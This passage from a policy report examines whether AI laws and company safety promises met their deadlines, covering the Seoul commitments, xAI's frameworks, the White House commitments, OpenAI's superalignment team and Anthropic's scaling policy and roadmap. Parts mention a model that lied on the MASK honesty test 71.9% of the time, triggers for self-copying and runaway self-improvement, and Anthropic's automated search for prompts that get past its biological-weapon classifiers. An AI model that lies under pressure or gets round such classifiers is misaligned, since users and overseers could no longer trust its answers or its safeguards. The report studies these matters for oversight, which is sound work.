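| Stop a harmful practice | EU bans of 2025 and 2026; Illinois employment law | None |
| Meet requirements that others still had to spell out | EU duties on general-purpose models | EU high-risk rules; EU marking of content from older systems; California's AI Transparency Act |
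| Run a programme to manage risk, with standards available | None | Colorado's 2024 law |

The EU's duties for general-purpose AI don't fit neatly into one row because they require both documents and substantive work on risk. The table omits New York's law and Illinois's SB 315 because their compliance dates have not arrived. Mills reports another case for the first row, a Connecticut law that since October 2026 has required employers to disclose in layoff notices whether AI played a part.

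The little evidence available is consistent with the first half of the hypothesis. A duty to publish is easy to meet on time because the company controls everything it needs and decides most of what the document contains. The deadlines for the bans also held, and firms could comply with those, too, without waiting for anyone else.

A missing standard is neither necessary nor sufficient for a compliance date to slip, though it gives everyone a respectable reason to ask for more time, and legislatures a respectable reason to grant it. Colorado's 2024 law gave firms some legal protection for following a risk-management framework that NIST, the US standards agency, had published in January 2023. The law's date still slipped, because many firms thought the duties too expensive and legislators were open to changing them. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models started on time, although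 the code of practice was late.

Other differences between these laws could also explain the pattern. SB 53 covers a few rich companies, whereas the high-risk rules apply to employers, banks and hospitals. SB 53 also took effect three months after it was signed, which left opponents little time to campaign, while the EU and Colorado allowed about two years. The EU's new bans had a short lead time too.

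Selection is the more serious difficulty, since publication duties may start on time mostly because politicians have already removed the requirements companies would have fought. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. SB 53 is roughly what remained after legislators removed the costly parts. New York's legislators had originally forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was removed in negotiations with Hochul.

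The Illinois audits will be a better test than any of these. The same few developers can already publish a document on time, but an audit also needs independent auditors and some agreement on what they should check.

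## Company promises to publish AI safety frameworks

In May 2024, before any law required it, sixteen AI companies each promised to publish a safety framework describing how they would assess and limit severe risks from their models. The deadline was the next international AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies made the same promise just before that date. By March 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework, though one was a draft, and in December 2025 the number was still twelve.

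### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the promises, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, on 21 May 2024 at a summit in Seoul. The policy database AGORA reproduces them in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company had to publish a framework that would:

- set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, and explain how it chose them
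- describe how it would keep risks below those thresholds, including how it would protect unreleased models from theft
- state what it would do if a model reached a threshold, and in the extreme case commit not to develop or deploy the model at all
- explain what part, if any, outsiders would play in checking all this

The commitments included no penalties or interim milestones, and nobody was appointed to judge whether companies had met them. Companies could change their approach as the science developed, provided they published their reasons.

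The companies had few of the excuses that railways or carmakers had, since they didn't have to invent anything or wait for a supplier. They could also copy existing frameworks. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Anthropic had published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Magic, a small company that had not yet signed, followed in July.

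Magic signed on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, along with the chipmaker Nvidia and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai. MLex (2025) reported the additions the same day.

### Who published

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, helped popularise these frameworks and keeps a list of them. The table combines the signatories with the list in the March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

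| Signed | Framework on METR's list | "Similar" document | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (draft) | IBM, Samsung | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
| February 2025 | Magic, Nvidia | None | MiniMax, 01.ai |

Ten of the original sixteen companies had published a framework by about the deadline, or twelve if IBM's and Samsung's documents count. The deadline seems to have influenced the companies that published. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* found only four frameworks in September 2024, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that companies announced over half of the frameworks in 2025. Like the Waterloo students whose coursework had an outside deadline, many companies finished close to theirs.

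After the deadline passed, progress almost stopped. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the same twelve companies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, as having failed to publish. The original signatories had 265 days to publish. Any that had published nothing by the start of December 2025 had taken more than twice that long, a delay ratio of at least 2.1. These signatories may have abandoned their promise rather than delayed it, as with the climate targets whose owners never reported a result.

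Some of the missing companies might say that they do not build frontier models, which the commitments define as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Others may have a framework but keep it private. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, for instance, requires signatories to give their framework to the EU's AI Office, but they have to publish only a summary, and only if that helps to assess or reduce risk. In either case, the company would not have fulfilled its promise to publish a framework.

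### Publishing something and publishing what was promised

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen companies nine days after the Paris summit opened. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. It found that ten companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. By this count, only the other six kept it in full and on time, whereas METR credits ten companies with a framework.

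The grades are one campaign group's judgement, but METR's comparison of the frameworks allows a rough check. It shows which ones include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, conditions for halting a model's release and conditions for halting its development. In March 2025, six of the twelve had all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta passes this test but failed the Midas Project's, so the exact number of passes depends on who is judging. METR's test is also slightly stricter than the commitments in one respect, because the commitments let a company base its thresholds on something other than capabilities, such as an estimate of risk.

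Cohere's published framework is far from the one it promised. It deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory decisions and insecure code, which are the main concerns of Cohere's business customers. These harms are serious, but most other companies wrote about biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control over AI. Cohere's framework also lacks all three elements above.

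The frameworks that do contain these elements are often vague. Meta's framework promises to prevent theft of its models only as far as is "commercially practicable". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, which makes it hard to prove that a company has broken a promise.

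Those standards are demanding for a young industry, and the researchers scored companies' written commitments rather than their conduct. But a company that adopted its peers' best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so a lack of known methods does not fully explain the low scores. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification, although they had promised in Seoul to explain such changes.

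A thin framework published on time therefore counts as a weakening, which a count of published documents misses.

### xAI's four frameworks

xAI has published a framework before a voluntary deadline, after another one and before a legal one, which allows a comparison within a single company.

| Date of the document | Deadline | Numerical limits on model behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 (draft) | Paris summit, 10 February 2025 | Eleven placeholders |
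| 20 August 2025 | 10 May 2025, set by xAI itself | Two |
| 30 December 2025 | 1 January 2026, set by California | The same two |
| 30 June 2026 | None specific to this version | None |

xAI's draft of 10 February 2025 arrived on the day the summit opened, but much of it was unfinished. Where a threshold should have been, xAI wrote "X%" or another letter, followed by an example. It described its plans for dealing with loss of control as "not yet fully developed" and promised an updated version within three months, which meant by 10 May. xAI's draft of 20 February 2025 repeated the three-month promise under the new date. That would have moved the deadline to 20 May, but the first date is the one that counts here.

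The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development". xAI later disclosed that it had begun training Grok 4 around September 2024, so the draft did not cover it. The company released Grok 4 in July 2025, two months after missing its own deadline. It did not publish a system card, the safety report that leading developers usually release with a new model (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Dan Hendrycks, an xAI safety adviser, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

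xAI's framework of 20 August 2025 was 102 days late. The company had given itself 89 days and took 191, a delay ratio of 2.1. Measured from the Seoul summit to the first finished version, the ratio is 456/265, or 1.7. This version had two firm limits. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 dangerous questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts what it knows when under pressure. The second limit was the same 50% that xAI had offered as an example in February.

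xAI soon released a model that exceeded the limit on lying. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, reports that the company launched Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in models that act on their own, as coding models often do. xAI had also left itself some room in the February draft, where it wrote that a release's benefits might outweigh the risk shown by a particular test.

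### Did the law make xAI punctual?

California's law on safety frameworks, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. xAI states in its framework of 30 December 2025 that the document complies with the law. The company had met the Seoul deadline only with placeholders and had missed its own deadline by more than three months, but it finished this framework two days before the law took effect. That timing is consistent with a legal duty making a company take a deadline seriously.

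But by December xAI also had a finished text to adapt. The new framework keeps most of the August wording and both numerical limits. xAI seems to have copied the text straight from the August file, because a footnote and a page number from that file appear in the middle of a sentence. The additions are mostly short, such as California's definition of catastrophic risk, references to published standards and a few details about security. They would take a few days to write, whereas for the August version xAI had to choose thresholds and build a test with outside biologists. If xAI had left that work until December, it might have missed California's deadline too.

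The August version of xAI's framework came a month after the criticism of Grok 4 and 18 days after the EU's duties on general-purpose models began. The criticism or the EU law may have prompted it more than xAI's own promise did, but one company and a handful of dates are too little evidence to tell.

The case for legal duties is stronger on timing than on content, because xAI itself declared that it complied. The law may even encourage vagueness. Stelling and colleagues point out that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so a company that writes a precise limit can be fined for exceeding it. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a separate, thinner document to satisfy SB 53 and kept its more detailed policy voluntary.

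xAI's framework of 30 June 2026 fits this concern. It follows the terms of the EU's code of practice and took effect a month before the European Commission gained its powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It covers more risks than the earlier versions, including large-scale manipulation, and makes a finding of acceptable risk a condition of public release. But the two numerical limits are gone. An outsider could compare a published MASK score with the old 50% limit, but cannot do the same with a promise that risks will be "acceptable".

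### The White House commitments

Anyone could see whether a company had published the framework it promised in Seoul, but most of the eight commitments that AI companies had made to the White House a year earlier were harder to check. Seven companies signed those commitments in July 2023, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and research their risks to society. They agreed to start immediately, so there is no deadline from which to calculate a delay ratio.

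*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on their wording. The team searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave the company a point for each question they found enough evidence to answer yes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and question. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

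The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped them comply, but they are also the largest developers of advanced models and have the most staff to write documents.

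| Commitment or part of one | Result |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 of 16 companies |
| Mark AI-generated images and audio | 92% average |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% average, eight companies at zero |
| Protect models from theft | 17% average, eleven companies at zero |
| Share information on risks with government | 2 of 16 companies |

Every company described its models' abilities, which it would have done anyway to sell them. The score for marking content is high partly because companies that made no images or audio got the points automatically. The eight companies that made either still averaged 84%.

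Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on protection against theft. The paper gives their average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% is possible. Eleven companies scored zero, and none of the other five met more than two of the three requirements, so the average cannot exceed 21%.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, since only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. The low score for security is weaker evidence of neglect than the low score for rewarding outsiders who report problems, because companies have good reason to keep their defences secret, while a reward attracts reports only if people know about it. Some signatories also had few models of their own to protect.

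The scores can be too generous as well. The researchers used only what companies wrote about themselves, and gave credit for a helpful step even when the company also did something that undermined it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also can't show whether a company did anything it would not have done without signing.

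Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what would count as fulfilling them, and that companies report publicly on each commitment, for example six months after signing. A company that had done nothing would then have to admit it, make something up or miss a public deadline.

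## Safety research and security goals at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic scored highest on the White House commitments, but each has dropped a more ambitious safety promise. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team it had set up ten months earlier to work out how to control AI much smarter than people by mid-2027. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training or releasing models that it could not make safe enough. It now publishes nonbinding safety goals with target dates, and has met most of those that have come due.

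### OpenAI's four-year goal

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. Aligning superintelligence means getting AI systems much smarter than humans to do what people intend. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, to be used over the four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the new team.

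At the time, OpenAI aligned its models mainly by having people rate their answers, a method that stops working once people can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, check that it could be trusted, and then run it at a huge scale to solve the rest of the alignment problem.

Leike described the schedule in episode 24 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2023). By mid-2025 the team wanted to know which techniques would make the automated researcher trustworthy. By mid-2026 it wanted to have mostly finished building it, which left a year to apply it to superintelligence. OpenAI's announcement did not include these informal interim milestones. Leike thought four years was ambitious but achievable, and soon enough to be useful if AI advanced quickly. If AI advanced slowly, the work might take longer but would also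 be less urgent. If the team failed for any other reason, he said, OpenAI would have to tell the public.

OpenAI also said it would count the problem as solved only if its evidence convinced other researchers in machine learning and AI safety.

The team ended before its first milestone. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining 25 or so members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for more. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike had written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

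The pledge was too vague for anyone to prove that OpenAI had broken it. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it would get equal amounts each year, or 1% to 2% in each of the first three years and the rest in the fourth. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem as a whole and expected other teams to contribute. With a yearly minimum, a shortfall would have been clear by July 2024.

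Time inconsistency is a plausible explanation. OpenAI's announcement also advertised jobs, and a large supply of computing power attracts researchers. Once they have joined, the company has less reason to give them chips that its products could use. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, responded with an approach that emphasized testing models under development over theoretical work on future ones. The planning fallacy explains less, because the team lasted only 22% of the planned four years, so nobody found out whether four years was enough.

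OpenAI's goal of solving alignment by July 2027 already counts as abandoned, because OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for it and its September 2026 report on automated research gives no date for reaching it. OpenAI writes in the report that it does not yet know how to reach fully self-improving AI that is also aligned.

### The research intern that arrived on time

OpenAI did meet a dated capability goal. In October 2025, Altman announced that the company aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a true AI researcher by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that he called the two dates "plausible", so they were closer to forecasts than promises. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration*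 (2026) that it had reached the first goal, which gives a delay ratio of about 1.0.

OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition allows for a lot of human help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, but failed 75% of the time at complex coding for the systems that run its models. A human intern might also need help with these tasks, so the figures do not refute OpenAI's claim, but they do show how much it depends on the definition of an intern.

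Aligning superintelligence was a harder goal than building the intern. The intern improved on tools that OpenAI's researchers already used, and the company judged it by its own measurements. Nobody knew how to align superintelligence, and outside experts had to agree that the effort had succeeded. The goals also had different priority inside the company. Altman described the intern and the AI researcher as the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research, whereas the alignment team had to ask for chips and was often refused.

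Leike's plan needed both AI that could do research and methods for trusting it. OpenAI has made considerable progress on the first and expects an automated researcher to work on alignment too, but it warns that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called that same week for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

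### Safeguards that fall due at a capability

Anthropic's first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, required its main safeguards when a model reached a given capability, rather than by a calendar date. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have stronger protections against misuse and theft before releasing it. The policy grouped these protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Models at the time needed ASL-2, and the next, more dangerous tier of models would need ASL-3.

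If AI advances faster than expected, a safeguard due in 2028 may arrive too late, but one with a capability trigger falls due sooner because it is required when a model reaches a certain capability. If AI advances slowly, the company does not have to build protections against a danger that does not exist yet. The delay ratio does not apply to such a promise because there is no planned time to divide by. The promise can still slip if the company releases the model without the safeguard, weakens the safeguard, raises the threshold or decides that the model has not reached it.

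The trigger worked at least once. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help novices make biological weapons, so it released the model with ASL-3 protections as a precaution. These included classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop them. This is the company's own account, but it is believable because the protections were in use when the model was released.

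However, Anthropic had weakened the security part of ASL-3 eight days before the release. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* records this and other revisions.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive independently would prompt more tests, instead of automatically requiring ASL-3 |
| October 2024 | Anthropic added a trigger for models that can greatly speed up AI research |
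| March 2025 | Anthropic dropped its promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause and introduced public goals |
| July 2026 | The trigger for automated research would not apply if overall AI progress was steady or slowing |

Anthropic weakened its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025. Previously, the only insiders the standard excluded from the threats it had to protect against were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic argued that someone seeking a biological weapon was more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to steal the model, and that few employees would be able to steal it. Both points are reasonable, but they were just as true earlier, and Anthropic changed the standard only when it was about to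 release a model that needed the protection.

The July 2026 change shows how hard it is to write a clear trigger. AI could do much of a company's research while progress stays at its old pace, perhaps because other sources of progress are shrinking. Anthropic decided that this case would not meet the trigger, which was meant to detect runaway self-improvement. It admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

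OpenAI also has capability triggers, and its response to one of them gives some evidence of how much they disrupt research. On 7 August 2026 the company found early signs that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" threshold for hacking ability, and moved the model's use into more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power that Astra-class models used in one type of training fell by 59%. But OpenAI calculates that other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so total use hardly changed. Because most of the chips can be put to other uses, a restriction on one model is easier to enforce than a halt to all research, but it also does little to slow a company down.

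### Did Anthropic break its promise to define ASL-4?

In 2023 Anthropic described only ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail, but promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. This was one of the policy's few interim milestones, and it was meant to ensure that the company decided what ASL-4 required before it had a model that needed it.

When Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025 with ASL-3 protections, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company had broken this promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy did define the capabilities that would require ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which test whether a model is getting close to those capabilities, and that these were still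 missing.

The two sides mostly agree on the facts and disagree about which version of the policy counts. Anthropic dropped the promise on 31 March 2025, 52 days before it released the model. It said that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, so defining one level at a time added needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. A spokesperson also denied that the company could change the policy whenever it liked, saying that the board has to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company accountable.

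The promise slipped when measured against its first announcement, the standard used for every other case here. Anthropic abandoned the promise shortly before it was due, although the published thresholds fulfilled part of it. Anthropic disclosed the change in the policy's changelog, but it was easy to miss. Obsolete found that the main web page listing past versions did not mention the change and that readers had to open a marked-up PDF to see it.

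### From a promise to pause to public goals

In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) in force from May 2025, Anthropic still promised publicly that it would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had adequate protections. The company would have to pause if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. This central promise remained in the policy until February 2026.

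The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still commits Anthropic to the ASL-3 protections, but it now only recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that a pause by one company might make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This situation had not yet arisen, but Anthropic wanted to prepare for it. Anthropic also says that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that one company might be unable to provide some of the protections future models would need. The research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable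 states "currently not possible" and thinks it would probably require help from national security agencies.

The thresholds had also proved unclear. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a very expensive pause.

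This is close to Kydland and Prescott's flood plain problem, except that Anthropic is both the government and the builder. Announcing the promise to pause made sense in 2023 because it could push the company's own staff to build safeguards and encourage rivals to make similar promises. But keeping it would hurt the company if rivals went ahead anyway. As with the 1970 fine on carmakers, the penalty was so large that outsiders had reason to doubt anyone would impose it. Williams and Freund already thought a pause was unlikely.

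The old policy also had an escape clause in a footnote. In the first version, it applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to lobby the US government to act on the risk. The company could have kept the promise and used this clause once its conditions were met. Williams and Freund think this would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk its own models added, and that it is better to be honest about a promise the company would not keep.

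Critics also have a reasonable case. Williams and Freund think Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks now that the promise is gone, because breaking a public promise would have damaged its reputation and perhaps prompted regulators to act. Many people had believed the promise was firm, and Anthropic did not correct them, which makes its new promises harder to trust. Other companies copied the original policy and may now weaken theirs too, without adding anything in return. If the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should also push harder for regulation. Williams and Freund share several of these concerns but became more positive about the new policy as they studied it, mainly because it requires regular public reports on risk.

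The promise to pause counts as abandoned, although part of it survives in a narrower form. Anthropic still commits to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if every competitor that will soon have one has strong protections and Anthropic's own are weaker. Companies know little about each other's unreleased models, so Anthropic may seldom be able to establish that either condition holds. Anthropic had also agreed in Seoul to promise a halt in extreme cases, but it published its reasons for the change, as the Seoul commitments require.

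### The Frontier Safety Roadmap, goal by goal

Since February 2026, Anthropic has published dated goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It calls them "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and expects the risk of public embarrassment to keep its staff working on them. Anthropic logs every change to the roadmap and keeps the original wording of finished or altered goals in *Previous goals*. Seven goals had closed by 19 October 2026, counting the two security projects separately. Dates in the table are in 2026 unless marked.

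| Goal | Date set | Target | Stated confidence | Outcome | Class and delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three ambitious security projects | 19 February | 1 April | High | Two begun; logged on 2 April | Held, 1.0 |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 19 February | 1 April | High | Finished 29 March | Held, 0.9 |
| Publish proposals for AI policy | 19 February | 1 July | None given | Logged as met on 8 July | Held or a few days late, at most 1.05 |
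| First phase of a study of an extremely secure research environment | 2 April | 15 May | None given | Finished 30 September; physical controls largely left out | Delay and weakening, 4.2 |
| Build a prototype that proves which model produced an output | 2 April | 30 September | None given | Finished 30 September | Held, 1.0 |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 19 February | 1 October | Moderate; high for some parts | Retired 19 October; parts done less fully than intended | Weakening, then abandonment |
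| Find ways around its safeguards as well as outside testers can | 19 February | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Finished 6 October | Held, 0.7 |

Anthropic met five of the seven goals, counting the policy proposals, which may have been up to a week late. This is a good record for voluntary goals. Anthropic also reported an outcome for all seven, while almost a third of the companies with climate targets for 2020 never reported a result. But three of the five goals it met required only choosing projects, writing a report or publishing proposals, which a company can do without outside help or a scientific advance.

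The data report shows that a company can meet a goal without producing much that outsiders can see. Anthropic had planned to set new goals based on the report, but the detailed wording also let it announce within six weeks that it would not. It did so on 5 May, saying that it was starting a major project on data retention and did not need a public deadline to drive the work.

The best result came in the search for ways around Claude's safeguards, a research problem with an uncertain outcome. Anthropic pays outside testers to find prompts that get past its classifiers for biological weapons, and it wanted an internal method at least as good as all of them together. It tried its automated system on eight questions against three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It needed one to two days, whereas the outside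 testers had weeks or months. Anthropic therefore met the goal 87 days early, which suggests that progress in AI can also speed up some safety work.

This result calls for caution for two reasons. Comparing the system with the best single entry on each question is not quite the same as comparing it with everything the testers found together. Anthropic also designed the test, ran it and judged that it had passed, and as of 19 October it had not published the detailed account it had promised.

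The prototype for checking outputs was also on time. It runs on Anthropic's live systems and tests whether an answer came from a particular model, which would help detect an attacker's tampering with the model. The company has since renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it thinks methods short of a proof may be good enough. The change could weaken the goal, depending on how much assurance the final system gives.

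The alignment goal had the worst outcome. Claude's constitution is a public document on how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic kept it up to date, measured its models against it, and used interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, in its recent assessments. But it tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended, and gives no reason for this. It also stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the constitution, after finding that the check caught nothing its other reviews had missed. That decision is defensible if those reviews stay as good as they were.

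In July Anthropic had also loosened a deadline within this goal. It had promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of an internal change, but now counts the 90 days from when it deploys a model trained on the changed version. Anthropic calls this a clarification, although it makes the deadline later. It retired the goal 18 days after the target date, and says it is still considering which alignment goals would be most effective. The roadmap was meant to cover security, safeguards, alignment and policy, but no longer has a target date for alignment.

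Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets these goals, grades its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version. Its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and all full-time employees can read the full roadmap, so many people could notice a false claim. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the procedures in its policy, but not whether the safeguards work. Anthropic's admission that it fell short on alignment makes its other reports somewhat more believable, but outsiders can't tell from phrases such as "broadly achieved" how much was missing.

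Five goals remained open after the October update.

| Goal | Date set | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Propose how governments can support evaluators who work inside AI companies | October 2026 | 15 December 2026 |
| Investigate misuse of its models with little or no human involvement | February 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI check them | February 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
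| Propose how governments could influence the pace of AI development, or explain why it will not | October 2026 | 15 January 2027 |
| Complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements | February 2026 | 1 July 2027 |

In February, Anthropic thought AI might be able to automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expected to have met most of its goals by then. Like the old policy, the roadmap connects a safety timeline to a capability timeline, but Anthropic no longer promises to wait if the safety work is late.

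### Does a change of priorities count as slippage?

The secure research environment had the longest delay of any goal. The project was to simulate, on a small scale, how Anthropic would work under extreme security, with isolated computer networks and matching physical protection. The first phase required only a list of the necessary components and a rough estimate of costs and timing. On 5 May, ten days before this phase was due, Anthropic postponed the deadline by 138 days, to 30 September. The plan had allowed 43 days from 2 April, and the work took 181, a ratio of 4.2.

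That ratio exaggerates the problem because the first deadline was very short. In February Anthropic had expected each project to answer its main questions within six months, and this phase finished about six months after the project began. The company went beyond the original requirement by building prototypes of isolated working environments to see how much they would slow its staff. But it did little on physical security, which had been part of the wider project from the start.

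Anthropic explained that it had moved people to its broader list of security improvements, which it thought would reduce risk more. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks would be practical within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. If both judgements were right, keeping to the May date would have made the company less secure. Penalizing every such change would encourage companies to finish outdated projects or to promise only what they were already sure to do. A change of priorities does not breach Anthropic's own standard, which is to try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot deliver.

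But nearly everyone who misses a deadline can name something more urgent. Many executives in Tonello's poll on climate targets cited cost or competing uses of capital, and OpenAI put other priorities ahead of its alignment team. If a company could avoid a recorded delay by calling another task more important, and was the only judge of that claim, very few voluntary deadlines would count as missed.

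The Anthropic delay should therefore count as slippage, but any record of it should include the reason, because slippage alone does not show that anyone acted badly. Anthropic moved resources from one safety goal to another and said so before the deadline, whereas Kahn's sources describe a safety team that could not get the resources OpenAI had publicly promised.

A company that says it has delayed one goal to speed up another could make the claim easier to check by setting an earlier date for the second goal. Anthropic listed no earlier date in its log for the security improvements that the delay was meant to speed up. In May, it said it expected significant progress on them within a few months, but in its October update it only added more improvements to the list and did not report how many were complete.

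## Which features separate the deadlines that slipped from those that held

Penalties alone don't decide whether a deadline holds. American railways missed their 2015 deadline for automatic brakes even though the regulator could fine them daily. Anthropic met five of its first seven public safety goals, and nobody could have fined it for missing them. The table below compares the cases on penalties and other features.

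A penalty counts as usable if an authority could have imposed it on everyone who was late without stopping production, transport or trade. A substitute counts as available if somebody was already selling it, or doing what the rule required, when the deadline was announced.

| Deadline | Force | Usable penalty | Interim milestones | Escape clause | Outside dependency | Substitute | Who could move it | Outcome | Delay ratio |
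|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US exhaust limits, 1975–76 | Law | No | No | One-year suspension | Unleaded petrol | No | EPA once, Congress | Delay, some weakening | 2.3 to 5.2 |
| California electric-car quota, 1998 | Law | Yes | Yes | Review every two years | Batteries | No | State air board | Weakening, early steps abandoned | 2.6, by sales |
| EU car CO2 limit, 2025 | Law | Yes | No | No | Chargers | Yes | EU legislators | Delay | Up to 1.3 |
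| EU car CO2 limit, 2035 | Law | Yes | Yes | Review in 2026 | Chargers | Yes | EU legislators | Pending, weakening likely | None yet |
| UK petrol-car ban, 2030 | Policy | No | Through the quotas | No | Chargers | Yes | Government | Postponed, then restored in part | None yet |
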